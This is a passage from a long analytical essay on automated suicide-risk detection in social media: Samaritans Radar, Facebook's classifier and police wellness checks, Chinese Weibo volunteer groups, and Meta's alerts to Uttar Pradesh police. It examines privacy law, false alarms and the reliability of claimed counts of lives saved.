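Ferns first told people who objected that they could make their tweets private. The charity already had a "whitelist" to exclude organisations that routinely used the trigger phrases. On 30 October it emphasised that individuals could also join the list by sending the charity a direct message on Twitter.

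Bernal (2014), in *Samaritans Radar*, raised two problems with the app's opt-out. People had to know about the app before they could opt out, and it did not notify them. Opting out also meant adding one's name to a list held by a mental-health charity, and people with bad experiences of psychiatric services might fear that this would mark them as "of interest". Bernal, a lecturer in information technology law, wanted the app to scan only people who had asked for it, much as callers choose to ring the helpline.

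OpenAI's Trusted Contact, which lets adults choose in advance who will be alerted if they may need help, is close to what Bernal wanted. An opt-in rule has drawbacks, because the most isolated people may be the least likely to sign up, and Radar would have left nearly all of the 1.64 million accounts unscanned. Samaritans never tested how many people would have agreed to be scanned.

### Whether a public tweet is fair to screen

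The charity's first defence, in its notes for the media, was that the tweets were public and "so user privacy is not an issue". Ferns compared the app to an automated search. The argument has some merit, since Radar showed subscribers only what they could have read themselves by scrolling back through the night's tweets. For that reason, celesteh thought it much less invasive than Facebook. Scourfield expected that many people would see it as benign surveillance.

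Bernal answered that public and private are the ends of a scale. Two people can have a private conversation in a pub. On Twitter, about 60% of active accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and a reply that began with a username appeared only in the timelines of people who followed both parties. Someone who tweeted at three in the morning could reasonably expect hardly anyone to notice. Radar deliberately removed that obscurity. Ferns told Newsbeat that much of its value lay in catching overnight tweets that followers would otherwise miss.

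On its own, Bernal's argument may be too broad, since it would also apply to a diligent friend or to Twitter's own emails of popular tweets. Baines's argument avoids this problem. The app sent the tweet together with a judgement that its writer might need help. The writer had published the tweet but not the judgement, which was new information about their health, produced by software and, if the 4% figure is roughly right, nearly always mistaken. On this view, consent is necessary even though anybody could have read the tweet, because somebody is drawing a conclusion about a person's mind and passing it on.

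One could reply that people draw such conclusions about each other all the time, and that advertisers' software does so on a far larger scale. Short answered that advertisers study interests to sell things, while Radar judged people's mental health and encouraged others to intervene. That distinction looks weaker if advertisers infer health as well, but that may mean they need consent too.

### The regulator's view

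On 4 November the charity argued that it was not legally responsible for the data. It said it was neither a data controller, which the Data Protection Act 1998 defined as whoever decided why and how to process personal data, nor a processor acting for somebody else. It added that if it was a controller, exemptions probably applied because "vital interests" were at stake.

*Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a second post on Baines's blog, Information Rights and Wrongs, rejected both claims. It argued that the charity could hardly offer a whitelist if it had no control over the scanning. The vital-interests condition covered matters of life and death, such as giving a hospital the medical history of someone hurt in a road accident. It applied only where the organisation could not reasonably get consent, and Samaritans could have asked for it.

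The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, gave its view in a letter to the charity on 19 December 2014. Baines obtained the letter under freedom-of-information law, and Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints it in full. The regulator found that the app had processed personal data, because it stored account identifiers and flagged tweets and because it singled people out for different treatment. It considered Samaritans the data controller. It also thought it highly likely that some flagged tweets revealed their writers' mental health, which would make them sensitive personal data, a category with extra legal protection.

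The Act let organisations process sensitive data that a person had deliberately made public, and Samaritans relied on this. The regulator replied that an organisation must still treat public data fairly. It wrote that an email from a respected charity carries weight, so readers would probably see a tweet differently once Samaritans had flagged it, even though the writer might not be in distress. It added that few people would expect their words to trigger such an email. The regulator also questioned whether a system in which only 4% of alerts were genuine could be fair, although it took that figure from the press. It noted that Samaritans had not done a full privacy impact assessment, and that most of the app's testers had some connection with the project.

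It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Act. The charity had already suspended the app, and no court tested the assessment. It did not rule out all screening of public posts, but judged screening by its accuracy and by what people would expect. It advised organisations not to collect the data if they were in doubt and could not ask permission. The letter doesn't discuss vital interests. A company that passes on the location of someone in the middle of a suicide attempt would have a much better claim to that exemption than Samaritans had, although data-protection law later limited what Facebook could do in the EU.

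### After the suspension

None of the objections to Radar depended on the use of force, since no police were sent and a subscriber who received an alert could do no more than any other follower. A perfectly accurate Radar would have stopped flagging song lyrics, but it would still have told strangers about people who had never agreed to it, and it would have been more useful to a stalker. Requiring consent would have answered most of the complaints, but it would not have shown whether police visits do any good.

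Samaritans suspended the app on 7 November, and Ferns (2014) said the charity would test changes to make it safe for subscribers and the people they followed. The charity apologised more fully a week later. On 10 March 2015 it closed Radar for good, and its chief executive, Catherine Johnstone, called the app "not the right online tool" (*Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently*, Civil Society, 2015). Samaritans then spent six months consulting the public and privacy experts about online support. It had deleted all the app's data, so nobody can check the 4% figure or find out whether any alert helped the person who wrote the tweet.

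## Facebook and Instagram, from 2017: alerts to the police

Samaritans Radar told a Twitter user's followers about a worrying tweet and left them to decide what to do. Facebook, which began scanning its users' posts in 2017, could alert the police.

Users had long been able to report a friend's post to Facebook. After the company introduced live video in early 2016, dozens of people broadcast suicide attempts, according to Marks's legal critique of Facebook's programme, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*. Newspapers asked what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was going to do about it, according to Techdirt's *The Internet Giant's Dilemma* (2019). In *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools*, Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis (2017) announced a limited test in the United States of software that would make the option to report suicide or self-injury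 more prominent on posts resembling ones people had reported before. The software would also send the most worrying posts to reviewers when nobody had reported them. In November 2017 Facebook began extending the scanning to other countries, though not to the European Union.

### From a post to a dispatcher

Facebook's engineers began with phrases that experts associated with suicide, but like Radar's list, these also caught people who were only exaggerating. The engineers replaced the phrases with a trained classifier, which ideally needed thousands or millions of examples both of what to find and of what to ignore. Facebook had relatively few confirmed posts by suicidal people. According to Card, everything else that users wrote far outnumbered these posts, so the team limited the examples to ignore to posts that users had reported and reviewers had cleared, such as the homework complaints.

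Marks objects that software trained in this way may predict only what users and moderators take for suicide risk, since Facebook has no medical records showing who went on to attempt suicide. Automatic scanning was meant to reach people whose danger nobody had noticed, but their posts will be scarce among the training examples because nobody reported them.

The engineers treated comments such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" as strong signs that friends were taking a post seriously. Text made up 80% of the weight in their best model, and reaction counts and other circumstances made up the rest. Facebook ran a mix of classifiers to maximise recall, which tends to bring more false flags. Chris Ditunno, who works at a peer-run mental-health centre in the Boston area, pointed out in Grasso's *Facebook's AI suicide prevention tool raises concerns for people with mental illness* that peer supporters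 routinely ask each other "How can I help you?" The comment may therefore mean that help has already arrived.

Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019) describes how the screening worked. The software gave nearly every post a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of imminent harm. A first reviewer read each flagged post without seeing the writer's name. If the danger seemed imminent, the post went to a smaller team with backgrounds in areas such as law enforcement or crisis hotlines, who could see more about the writer. Software ordered the queue, and reviewers of live video could skip to the moments when comments and reports clustered.

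Software also pieced together clues to the person's location, and in the United States the call usually went to a local 911 centre, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk*. Facebook did not disclose how reviewers decided whether to call. Users could not opt out, and Emily Cain, a Facebook spokeswoman, told Business Insider that people opted in by using Facebook.

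Marks adds that American police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe this is necessary to prevent physical harm. Stopping a suicide attempt clearly qualifies, but Marks doubts that a prediction should qualify when nobody outside the company knows how accurate it is.

### What the published numbers count

In November 2017 Facebook said its software had prompted more than 100 wellness checks in a month, not counting those that began with a user's report. Card put the total at over 1,000 by September 2018. In November 2018 Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, told NPR that there had been 3,500 reports in the past year, about ten a day, again not counting checks prompted by users' reports.

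Card's and Davis's figures are hard to reconcile. If both counted the same thing, more than two thirds of the year's checks took place in its last ten weeks. Card's total may have been out of date, or Davis may have included reports that the software only moved up the queue. Zuckerberg described the 3,500 as people "who needed help". By January 2019, according to a Telegraph headline that Marks cites, the Facebook executive Nick Clegg was claiming that the company had saved "thousands" from suicide. But the 3,500 is a count of calls to the authorities, regardless of what the officers found.

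Facebook also reported that its software got the most concerning reports to local authorities twice as quickly as other reports. A reviewer needs less time to judge a post about an attempt under way than a less urgent one, so these reports might well have gone out faster even without the software. Facebook gave no times, so the gain could be minutes or hours.

Facebook rarely called the police. The imaginary platform described earlier sent officers to 5,720 of its 10 million users every month. Facebook had more than two billion users, not all of whom it scanned, and prompted about 300 checks a month. Its reviewers must have passed on to the police only a tiny share of the worrying posts, so the imaginary platform's PPV of 12.6% can't serve as an estimate of Facebook's, which could have been much higher. This selectivity also limits how much the programme can help. Marks cites an estimate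 of up to 25 million non-fatal suicide attempts a year worldwide. Even if all 3,500 checks had interrupted an attempt, Facebook would have reached far fewer than 1% of those its users made.

Facebook has never published how many checks found an emergency, or what happened to the people afterwards. When Marks asked, Cain replied by email that the company mostly did not know, because first responders usually keep the outcome confidential, though they occasionally report back. But according to a New York Times passage quoted by Techdirt, Facebook said that it did not track outcomes, for privacy reasons. Either way, the company could have asked police forces for anonymous totals.

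Davis told NPR that releasing too much detail would let people "play games with the system". That is a reason to keep the trigger phrases secret, but publishing the percentage of visits that found a person in danger seems unlikely to help anyone do that.

### Four police reports

The closest thing to outcome data is a New York Times article of 31 December 2018, for which the reporter Natasha Singer reviewed police reports from four cases. According to Advisory Board, a health-care research company, she concluded that the programme does not always work as intended.

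In one reported case in Ohio, Facebook warned the police that a woman might be suicidal. She told the officers that she was not, but they said they would take her to hospital against her will if she refused to go, and she had to undergo a psychiatric evaluation.

In Rock Hill, South Carolina, a Facebook employee helped officers find a man who was trying to livestream a suicide attempt, according to TheBlaze. The company had built the system for cases like this.

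In the article's other examples, Techdirt notes, officers sometimes prevented a suicide and sometimes arrived too late. Business Insider adds that in one case the police gave the newspaper personal information about the person Facebook had flagged.

The Ohio visit may have been a false alarm, as critics usually assume, but neither the woman's denial of suicidal thoughts nor the officers' decision to take her to hospital shows whether the flag was right. She could have denied having such thoughts because she feared being locked up, and the officers could have acted because they feared blame. A useful count of outcomes would therefore need to include what the hospital found. Four reports out of thousands of checks also can't give a rate, especially if the newspaper picked the most striking ones.

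Marks worries more about visits that turn violent. In January 2018 police in Kansas shot dead a high-school student, John Albers, after somebody told 911 that he had threatened suicide in a video chat. That May, officers entered the home of the former army analyst Chelsea Manning with guns drawn after people saw her tweets and called the police. People made those calls, not Facebook's software, so the cases show what a call can lead to but not how often Facebook's calls had such results. The ethicists Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen, quoted in *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, write that American police killed 1,362 people with mental-health issues between 2015 and August 2020, 23% of all the people they killed. Nobody can work out the risk of a visit from these figures without knowing how many visits there were.

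Toomey, a legal scholar who once worked for Cornell University's police, gives the opposite impression in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*. Welfare checks made up a large part of the department's nightly work, and Toomey knew of none that escalated dangerously. However, a campus police force visiting students is probably gentler than most.

Outside the United States, a police visit could also lead to prosecution. Facebook alerted police in other countries, including India. When Marks was writing in 2019, attempting suicide was punishable by up to a year in prison in Singapore, where Facebook had its Asia-Pacific headquarters.

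### Medicine or emergency response

In 2019 Barnett and Torous, in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation*, used the programme to illustrate how machine learning was advancing faster than clinical evidence. New Atlas reports that they considered it equivalent to medical research, and CBS News reports that they wanted review by outside experts and informed consent from the people whose data it used. Marks similarly points out that researchers who predict suicide from patients' records need approval from an independent ethics board and publish their methods, while Facebook had an internal ethics board that it consulted when it chose to. He proposes independent ethics approval, a committee that monitors the programme for harm, a clear way to opt out, and a preference for referrals to counselling over police visits.

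Dan Muriello, one of the engineers, answered that "we're not doctors" and that the team only wanted to get information to the right people quickly. In 2021 the company added a note to its old posts that the algorithms are not intended to diagnose or treat any condition.

Toomey makes a better argument for the same position. Finding somebody in immediate danger is an emergency service, like a neighbour phoning the police, and neighbours do not need an ethics board. People who make such calls are also often wrong. In a case described in The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention*, an acquaintance reported Alicia Raimundo, a mental-health advocate, for posting song lyrics, and police spent two hours in her hotel room. The following winter she posted that she was suicidal and a friend reported it, but by her account Facebook did nothing. Toomey thinks software need not be much better than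 this to be an improvement.

This does not settle the matter, because the software adds to the reports of worried friends rather than replacing them. Each extra visit it prompts therefore has to be worth making, and these visits soon outnumbered the others. Mosseri (2020), the head of Instagram, which Facebook owns, wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that software had first detected more than 80% of the American accounts the company escalated between August and October 2020. Friends would presumably have reported some of those people later. Classing the programme as an emergency response does not exempt it from measurement, since ambulance services also test their methods. Toomey and Marks would both like to see data based on actual suicides.

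They disagree more deeply about consent. Toomey argues that people who opt out are probably more likely to be suicidal than people who opt in, and that nobody has a right to attempt suicide without interference. The first claim is plausible, but nobody has tested it on Facebook's users. The second would justify stopping an attempt under way, but it gives less support for scoring everybody else's posts.

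Dan Reidenberg, who directs the charity Suicide Awareness Voices of Education and helped Facebook design its tools, defended the company by arguing that the need was urgent. Reidenberg told the Daily Dot that new treatments had failed to lower the American suicide rate in 50 or 60 years, and that research takes an average of 17 years to go from an idea to publication. Reidenberg accepted that false alarms and poorly trained officers were problems, but said that Facebook does not control the police. Glen Coppersmith, whose company Qntfy analyses tweets for signs of suicide risk, told The Ringer that Facebook was one of the few companies with enough data to make a real difference, and that critics should forgive early mistakes.

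David Luxton, a psychologist at the University of Washington, replied in the same article that without randomised trials nobody could tell how well the tools worked. Counting the people who click on a helpline would not show this. Coppersmith's plea for patience was reasonable in 2017, but the programme is now in its tenth year. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour* (Shoib, Chandradasa and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 28 articles and found few quantitative studies of prevention on Facebook. It concluded that large, well-designed studies are still needed to determine whether Facebook's algorithm lowers suicide rates.

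In *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), members of the team described the competing ethical values they weighed when designing the tools. Cain said the company had decided to "err on the side of providing people who need help with resources". This is a sensible rule for showing someone a helpline number, but a much weaker one for police visits, because people flagged by mistake may end up in hospital against their will.

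In *Facebook Is Calling the Cops on Sad Users*, Brown (2019) suspects that the company is mainly protecting itself from criticism and lawsuits. Techdirt answers that the public had demanded action. Both can be true, and either pressure would push the company to set its threshold for alerting the police too low.

Marks also told NPR that people afraid of a police visit might stop talking openly about suicide. A 25-year-old whom the Daily Dot calls Thea described a similar effect from Facebook's mildest response, a message suggesting that she contact a friend or a helpline. She received it after writing that she was tired of living. She had posted so that friends with similar feelings would know they were not alone, and was no longer sure she could do that. She also said that Facebook had alerted her partner and an acquaintance, which the company denied.

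### Why the European Union went without

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives health data special protection. To use it, a company generally needs the person's explicit consent or one of a short list of exemptions. *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems* (Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues, 2021) argues that consent must be specific and informed, and that most Facebook users seem unaware of the scanning. Using the site, which Cain regards as opting in, would not meet that standard.

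The rule applies only if a suicide score is health data. Facebook told Business Insider that it did not classify the scores as sensitive health information. That position is hard to defend under European law, and the British regulator had already rejected a similar one when it judged that Radar's flags probably revealed the mental health of the people whose posts it flagged.

The GDPR has an exemption for protecting someone's life, but it covers health data only when the person cannot give consent. It might allow Facebook to pass on the location of someone who is unconscious. The exemption is a poor fit for the scanning, because the software scores everyone who posts, and nearly all of them could give or refuse consent.

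HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, applies to hospitals and insurers but not to social networks. Facebook kept low scores for 30 days, and did not answer when Business Insider asked how long it kept high ones. Celedonia and colleagues suggest giving social networks duties like a doctor's, including care, loyalty and confidentiality. Doctors may break confidentiality when a patient is in danger, so these duties would still allow a company to call the police, but only in the user's interest and not its own.

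Facebook approached Ireland's data-protection regulator about expanding the tool in early 2019, TheJournal.ie reports. In November 2020 it introduced a reduced version in the EU, which could make posts less visible or delete those it rated very likely to break the rules. The software could not send posts to a reviewer, so the company could hide a person's words without anybody considering whether the writer needed help. The full system reached the UK in April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data-protection regulator. In the UK announcement, Mosseri still hoped for similar progress in the EU.

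Comparing suicide rates in the EU, which was excluded, with those elsewhere would not show whether the alerts work, because a few thousand checks a year across the rest of the world would be far too few to measurably affect national rates.

### What Meta does now

Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, describes much the same system in *Suicide prevention*. Software looks for worrying phrases and comments on Facebook and Instagram and sets the order in which reviewers see cases. The reviewers contact emergency services if they think the risk is imminent. Instagram also notifies parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm. Meta writes that its alerts "have saved lives", but does not report the number of visits or their outcomes. In September 2025, after criticism that social networks were cutting moderators, Davis told the Irish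 broadcaster RTÉ that the company still used human reviewers.

### Reports made in bad faith

The reviewers also have to catch users who misuse the reporting button. In *When "Help" Becomes a Weapon*, Smith, who has a public profile, describes a week of messages from Facebook offering support, although she was well and had written nothing to suggest otherwise. She concluded that a person or organisation was repeatedly reporting her as suicidal, and compared this to swatting, in which a hoax emergency call sends armed police to someone's home.

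She may be right, but she had no proof. Facebook's explanation of the messages mentioned both user reports and automatic detection, and a classifier's mistake would look the same to her as a user report. No one sent the police. The harm she describes is intimidation by a message implying that she is unstable. No one else can see the message, and she cannot trace its source.

The design leaves room for malicious reports. Meta sends users' reports and software flags through the same review, which can end in a wellness check. Facebook's engineers described reports from friends and family, along with the comments on a post, as their strongest signal, and a stranger who reports someone out of malice exploits that trust. Zachary Mallory, a volunteer crisis counsellor who writes on Facebook about living with mental illness, told The Ringer that people they barely know often flag even their hopeful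 posts. It is hard to tell from a single report whether the sender is malicious or clumsily trying to help. Meta could look for accounts that repeatedly report the same person and whose reports reviewers keep dismissing, but its public description of the system does not mention this.

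## China and India: searches of social media that lead to rescuers and police

Facebook's software scored nearly everything its users posted. In China, university researchers and volunteers from outside the company search the microblog site Weibo, mainly in places where people gather to write about suicide. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, Meta alerts the police to suicidal posts, and officers sometimes reach the person within minutes. The Chinese volunteers and the Indian police each claim to have prevented thousands of suicides.

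### How a 94% accurate classifier missed 40% of the posts

For *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Chinese Microblogs with Psychological Lexicons* (2014), Huang, Zhang and colleagues collected more than 30,000 posts by 53 Weibo users whose suicides they had confirmed, which was unusually good material for an early classifier. They identified 614 of these posts as suicidal and mixed them with 6,140 posts by other users. Their best classifier labelled 94% of the posts correctly but missed 40% of the suicidal ones.

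Only one post in eleven was suicidal, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about 91% accurate. One of the team's weaker classifiers was 92% accurate even though it found only a quarter of the suicidal posts. Another, at 88%, was less accurate than a program that flagged nothing.

In the test, 79% of the flagged posts were suicidal. If one post in 1,000 were suicidal, then at the same error rates fewer than 4% of flagged posts would be suicidal.

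A lower accuracy can be the better result if the test data are more balanced or the task is harder. *Latent Suicide Risk Detection on Microblog via Suicide-Oriented Word Embeddings* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reported an accuracy of just over 91% on a nearly even mix of 3,652 suicidal users and 3,677 others, where flagging nobody would score about 50%. The task was also harder because the classifier saw only the users' ordinary posts, which seldom hinted at suicide. The suicidal users had written far more openly in comments under the last posts of Weibo users who had died.

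Chinese users call a comment thread where people confide their troubles a "tree hole", after a tale about a man who told his secrets to a tree. The largest is under the last post of a student known as Zoufan, who died in 2012. By 2021 some 350,000 people had left more than two million comments there. Trained annotators judged that 10.3% of 27,007 comments from April 2017 expressed suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The base rate for software searching this thread is therefore much higher than on a general social network, but only 134 of the comments, or 0.5%, suggested a recent or imminent attempt.

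### A message with an offer of help

*Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the project the annotators worked on. The team trained a classifier on the annotated comments and ran it on the Zoufan thread for a year from July 2017. It flagged 24,727 of 387,823 comments, written by 12,486 people.

The team sent each of them a private message with some encouragement, details of hospitals and helplines, links to questionnaires and an offer to chat with a counsellor. The twelve certified counsellors, whose average age was 23, had three hours of training for the project and monthly supervision. They aimed to persuade people to seek professional help. The published protocol has no step for calling relatives or the police.

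About 44% of the people contacted completed the questionnaires or wrote back. Of the 1,403 who gave usable answers, 90% had recently thought about hurting themselves or that they would be better off dead. Half had a plan, usually a vague one, and 39% had attempted suicide before. More than half had never asked anyone for help. These answers suggest that the software was finding people at risk, though people flagged by mistake would have had less reason to fill in the forms.

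Liu and colleagues compare the 44% with earlier findings that about 5% of college students seek professional help. The comparison is unfair, since completing a questionnaire is much easier than seeing a psychiatrist. They also report that 69% of respondents found the approach acceptable, but they counted the midpoint of a seven-point scale as acceptance. The 968 respondents were 8% of everyone the team had messaged, and nobody knows what most of the others thought.

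The team compared the users' posts in the month before the counselling with those in the month after. Death-related words fell from 0.37% to 0.31% of all words. The share of words about the future rose by a statistically significant amount, but too little to show at two decimal places. The study had no control group. The software picked people out just after they had written something despairing, so many would probably have written less about death a month later anyway. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as regression to the mean, and recommend a randomised trial.

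The project's mistakes did little damage, because they led only to unwanted messages that no one but the recipient saw. But it had no further step for the 6,944 people who never responded, some of whom may have been in the most danger.

### The Tree Hole volunteers

In 2018 Huang Zhisheng, an artificial-intelligence researcher in Amsterdam who had no part in the 2014 classifier, founded a volunteer group that does take further steps. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021), which Huang co-wrote, describes how the group works. Its software applies rules to each comment, using a store of linked facts about suicide methods, times, places and wishes. It rates the comment from 0 to 10, with higher levels for plans that are more definite and closer in time. At level 6 the writer has a plan but no date, and at level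 10 an attempt may be under way.

Volunteers receive the comments at level 6 or above, contact the writer by private message and reassess the risk. They offer to talk if the level is below 8, and otherwise search the writer's posts for clues to their family and friends, whom they then warn. They may also call the police, particularly at levels 9 and 10, according to BBC News' *The Chinese suicides prevented by AI from afar*. The group had 389 volunteers in 2021, including more than 60 experts in psychiatry and psychology, and gave the non-professionals over 20 hours of training.

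Between November 2018 and May 2020 the software produced 5,766 high-risk alerts about 3,236 users. Only 348 of these, about 6%, were at level 8 or above, so the group could handle most cases without telling anybody else.

In an early check of 163 alerts, the group judged 82% to be correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of High Suicide Risk Messages From Users of a Social Network*, later read all the high-risk messages and found that 5.7% expressed no definite suicidal thoughts. Some of these came from people urging others to stay alive. The first check probably found a higher error rate because an alert needed more than a writer with suicidal thoughts to count as correct. Neither check measured how many of the writers went on to attempt suicide.

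Volunteers who involve other people can't control what those people do. Sixth Tone's *Keeping an Ear Open to Weibo’s Suicidal Whispers* (2019) describes a woman in Hainan who had written that she planned to kill herself after her birthday. Zhou Zihan, a volunteer and psychological consultant, kept in touch with her. When the woman resigned the day after her birthday, Zhou wanted to tell the police. A volunteer in Hainan objected that the woman was not in danger and that the group had already bothered her too much. Zhou told the police anyway and asked them to check on the woman without disturbing her. Instead, officers told all her former colleagues that she had depression, and the Hainan volunteer left the group.

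Zhou would still make the report, and blames the way the police handled it. Zhou later talked to a local officer about how to approach suicidal people, and when the woman had another crisis, a female member of the police staff went to talk with her. This suggests training can reduce the harm, but volunteers who find people across China can't prepare every police station in advance.

Relatives can be unhelpful too. BBC News reports that one mother sneered at a warning about her daughter and took it seriously only after the police had stopped the daughter from attempting suicide. Li Fan, a student whom the group helped save, had fallen out with his mother before his attempt. The group's guidelines cover domestic violence and distress connected with homosexuality, and in such cases a call to the family could put the person in more danger or reveal a secret.

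The searches can be intrusive. Zhao and Liu (2020), in *AI gives potential suicides pause for thought*, describe the search for a 19-year-old who had gone to a hotel in Chengdu and used a pseudonym. Volunteers visited eight hotels and questioned the receptionists. The intrusion is easy to defend because she had already lost consciousness. The same methods would be much harder to justify for someone who had only confided in a tree hole because friends and family would not look there.

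### Police in Uttar Pradesh

The Indian arrangement began with an agreement in March 2022, according to a police officer quoted by NDTV. When Meta's reviewers judge a post to be high-risk, the company phones and emails the state police. Srivastava (2026), in *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man*, describes the police response. Officers usually receive a phone number linked to the account. They look up who registered the SIM card, obtain the phone's live location through the servers of a special police unit, and send the details to local officers and the emergency service. They aim to arrive within 15 minutes.

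NDTV and Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) reported that officers took 16 minutes to reach a student in Bareilly in 2025 and eight minutes to reach a man in Meerut in June 2026. The student was already ill, and the police got the man to hospital. On 25 November 2026 the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported another eight-minute response, in Ghaziabad, where officers found a young man injured and unconscious on his bed. These were real emergencies, and minutes may have mattered. But the police choose which cases to publicise, so the typical response may be slower.

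Police can't always find a person by tracing a phone. In Unnao district, a 19-year-old's number was registered in somebody else's name, so an officer showed the young man's video to villagers until the village head helped identify the house. The officer found him preparing to attempt suicide. In Kanpur Dehat, police went door to door with a college student's photograph. When they found her, she said she had posted the video only to get views and hadn't known it was public. The officers, whose search had already alerted her neighbours, counselled her for more than an hour about the consequences of such a post, including police visits and local gossip.

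Officers have no set procedure for the conversation that follows and almost never have mental-health training. In Firozabad, the head of the local police station asked a 22-year-old debt collector why he wanted to die. The officer talked about Indian women cricketers who had struggled early in their careers, gently warned the man of legal consequences, and asked his parents not to scold him. In Rae Bareli, the police sent a woman constable to talk to a young woman and quietly checked on her over the following days.

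The warning about legal consequences had little basis by then. India's Mental Healthcare Act of 2017 presumes, unless proved otherwise, that a person who attempts suicide is under severe stress, and protects them from punishment. The criminal code that took effect in July 2024 dropped the general offence of attempting suicide, but still punishes attempts meant to make a public servant act or refrain from acting. Someone in crisis is unlikely to know this and may take an officer's warning as a threat of arrest. The 2017 Act also requires the government to provide care and rehabilitation after an attempt, but the police have no clear way to arrange that.

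### Who counts the lives saved

Huang's group and the Uttar Pradesh police claim to have saved lives, as does Gaggle, an American company that monitors pupils' accounts for schools. Liu and colleagues count replies and words, and make no such claim.

Yang, Xia and colleagues write that the Tree Hole group "prevented 3,629 potential suicides" between July 2018 and December 2020. The number comes from forms on which volunteers graded their own work from 1 to 5. More than half, 1,969 people, are at grade 3, which means that a volunteer exchanged several messages with somebody whose suicidal mood then eased. The other 1,660 are at grades 4 and 5, which require the volunteer to have made closer contact or called on others, and even these grades refer to preventing suicide "temporarily". The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell who later died. A volunteer told BBC News that one woman killed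 herself after seeming better every day following her rescue.

The forms may also count the same person more than once. Each member of a rescue team fills in a form, and the forms for January 2019 to March 2020 add up to 7,844 people, more than twice the 3,236 users the software flagged over a slightly longer period. Some of the extra people may have come from other threads, but the paper doesn't describe any check for duplicates.

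The Uttar Pradesh police publish running totals, counted from 1 January 2023, of the suicides they say they have prevented by working with Meta. The press has repeated these totals, beginning with NDTV's *Meta's Collaboration With UP Police Help Prevent 457 Suicides In 1.5 Years*. Knocksense's *From alerts to action* and The Tribune give later totals.

| Period ending | Alerts from Meta | "Lives saved" | Reported by |
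|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2024 | about 740 | 457 | NDTV |
| After just over two years | almost 1,200 | 1,024 | Knocksense |
| 25 August 2025 | not given | 1,315 | NDTV |
| November 2025 | not given | 1,597 | Srivastava |
| 31 May 2026 | not given | 3,011 | The Tribune |

Between the first two rows, the police received about 460 more alerts but claimed to have saved 567 more lives, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the method of counting changed. In the six months to May 2026, the claimed total grew by about 1,400, nearly as much as in the previous three years. Meta may have begun to send far more alerts, or the police may have begun to count more generously.

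None of the statements includes the number of visits that found no danger. About 283 alerts in the first row did not end in a rescue, and the police said this was because officers could not reach the person, for example because the location was vague or the phone was off. Taken literally, that explanation means everyone they reached was about to die. The student in Kanpur Dehat said she wasn't, and the police have not said whether they counted her.

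Most people survive a suicide attempt, so interrupting one does not always save a life. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that there are 10 to 20 attempts for every death. If all 3,011 visits had interrupted an attempt of average danger, they would have prevented roughly 150 to 300 deaths, which would still be an impressive achievement for a police social media office.

A better count needs a comparison with similar people whom nobody reached, and all three projects have records of such people. The Uttar Pradesh police could find out what happened to the people behind those 283 alerts. Liu's team could check how many of its 6,944 non-responders were still posting a month later, and Huang's group could do the same for the 5,283 cases in which a volunteer got no reply. This would be weak evidence, because people who don't answer may differ from those who do and an account can fall silent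 for many reasons, but it would be better than assuming that everyone they reached would otherwise have died.

### When no clinic is available

Supporters can accept that the counts are inflated and still defend the visits, because in much of Uttar Pradesh people would otherwise get no help. India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people. The Firozabad man's parents were at home and did not know anything was wrong. An untrained officer who sits down and listens may be a poor substitute for a crisis team, but none was coming.

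Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta in India, told Srivastava that police officers, teachers and community health workers can all give psychological first aid, which means listening without judgement and then linking the person to help. He added that this isn't therapy and that people who need an expert must be able to reach one. The shortage of experts makes police visits valuable, but it also limits how long the benefit lasts. The officer in charge of the police's social media centre asked what would happen if somebody tried again a month later. In January 2026 the police were still discussing with UNICEF whether it could provide counsellors by phone.

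In China, the volunteers have tried to provide the aftercare themselves. One psychologist kept in regular contact with eight people she had helped to rescue. Another volunteer told Sixth Tone about sleeping only three or four hours a night.

A shortage of clinics is a good reason to contact people, but not in itself a reason to send the police. Liu's team wrote to more than 12,000 people in a year with twelve counsellors, and a mistaken message did not expose anyone to their neighbours. The police are needed when a person can no longer reply, or says that an attempt has begun. In February 2019 the Tree Hole software flagged a comment by a 21-year-old whom the press called Lü Xiaokang. Zhou wrote to him, and he talked about his depression and gave some personal details. Five days later he wrote that he had begun an attempt. The volunteers used those details to send the police, who got him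 to hospital without anyone having to show his picture to strangers.

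## School monitoring software in the United States

The Tree Hole volunteers and the police in Uttar Pradesh had to find out who had written a worrying post. An American school that monitors its pupils' accounts already has the writer's name, timetable and parents' phone numbers. It can call the pupil out of class to see a counsellor, a much milder step than sending officers to a stranger's home. But the software scans private drafts as well as messages, and pupils can hardly avoid it.

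Demand for monitoring software grew after the pandemic, when nearly every child received a school laptop or tablet, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* by Bryan and Lurye (2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle, the company they examined most closely, covers about 1,500 school districts and 6 million pupils. Its competitors include GoGuardian, Securly and Lightspeed Alert.

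### What the software reads

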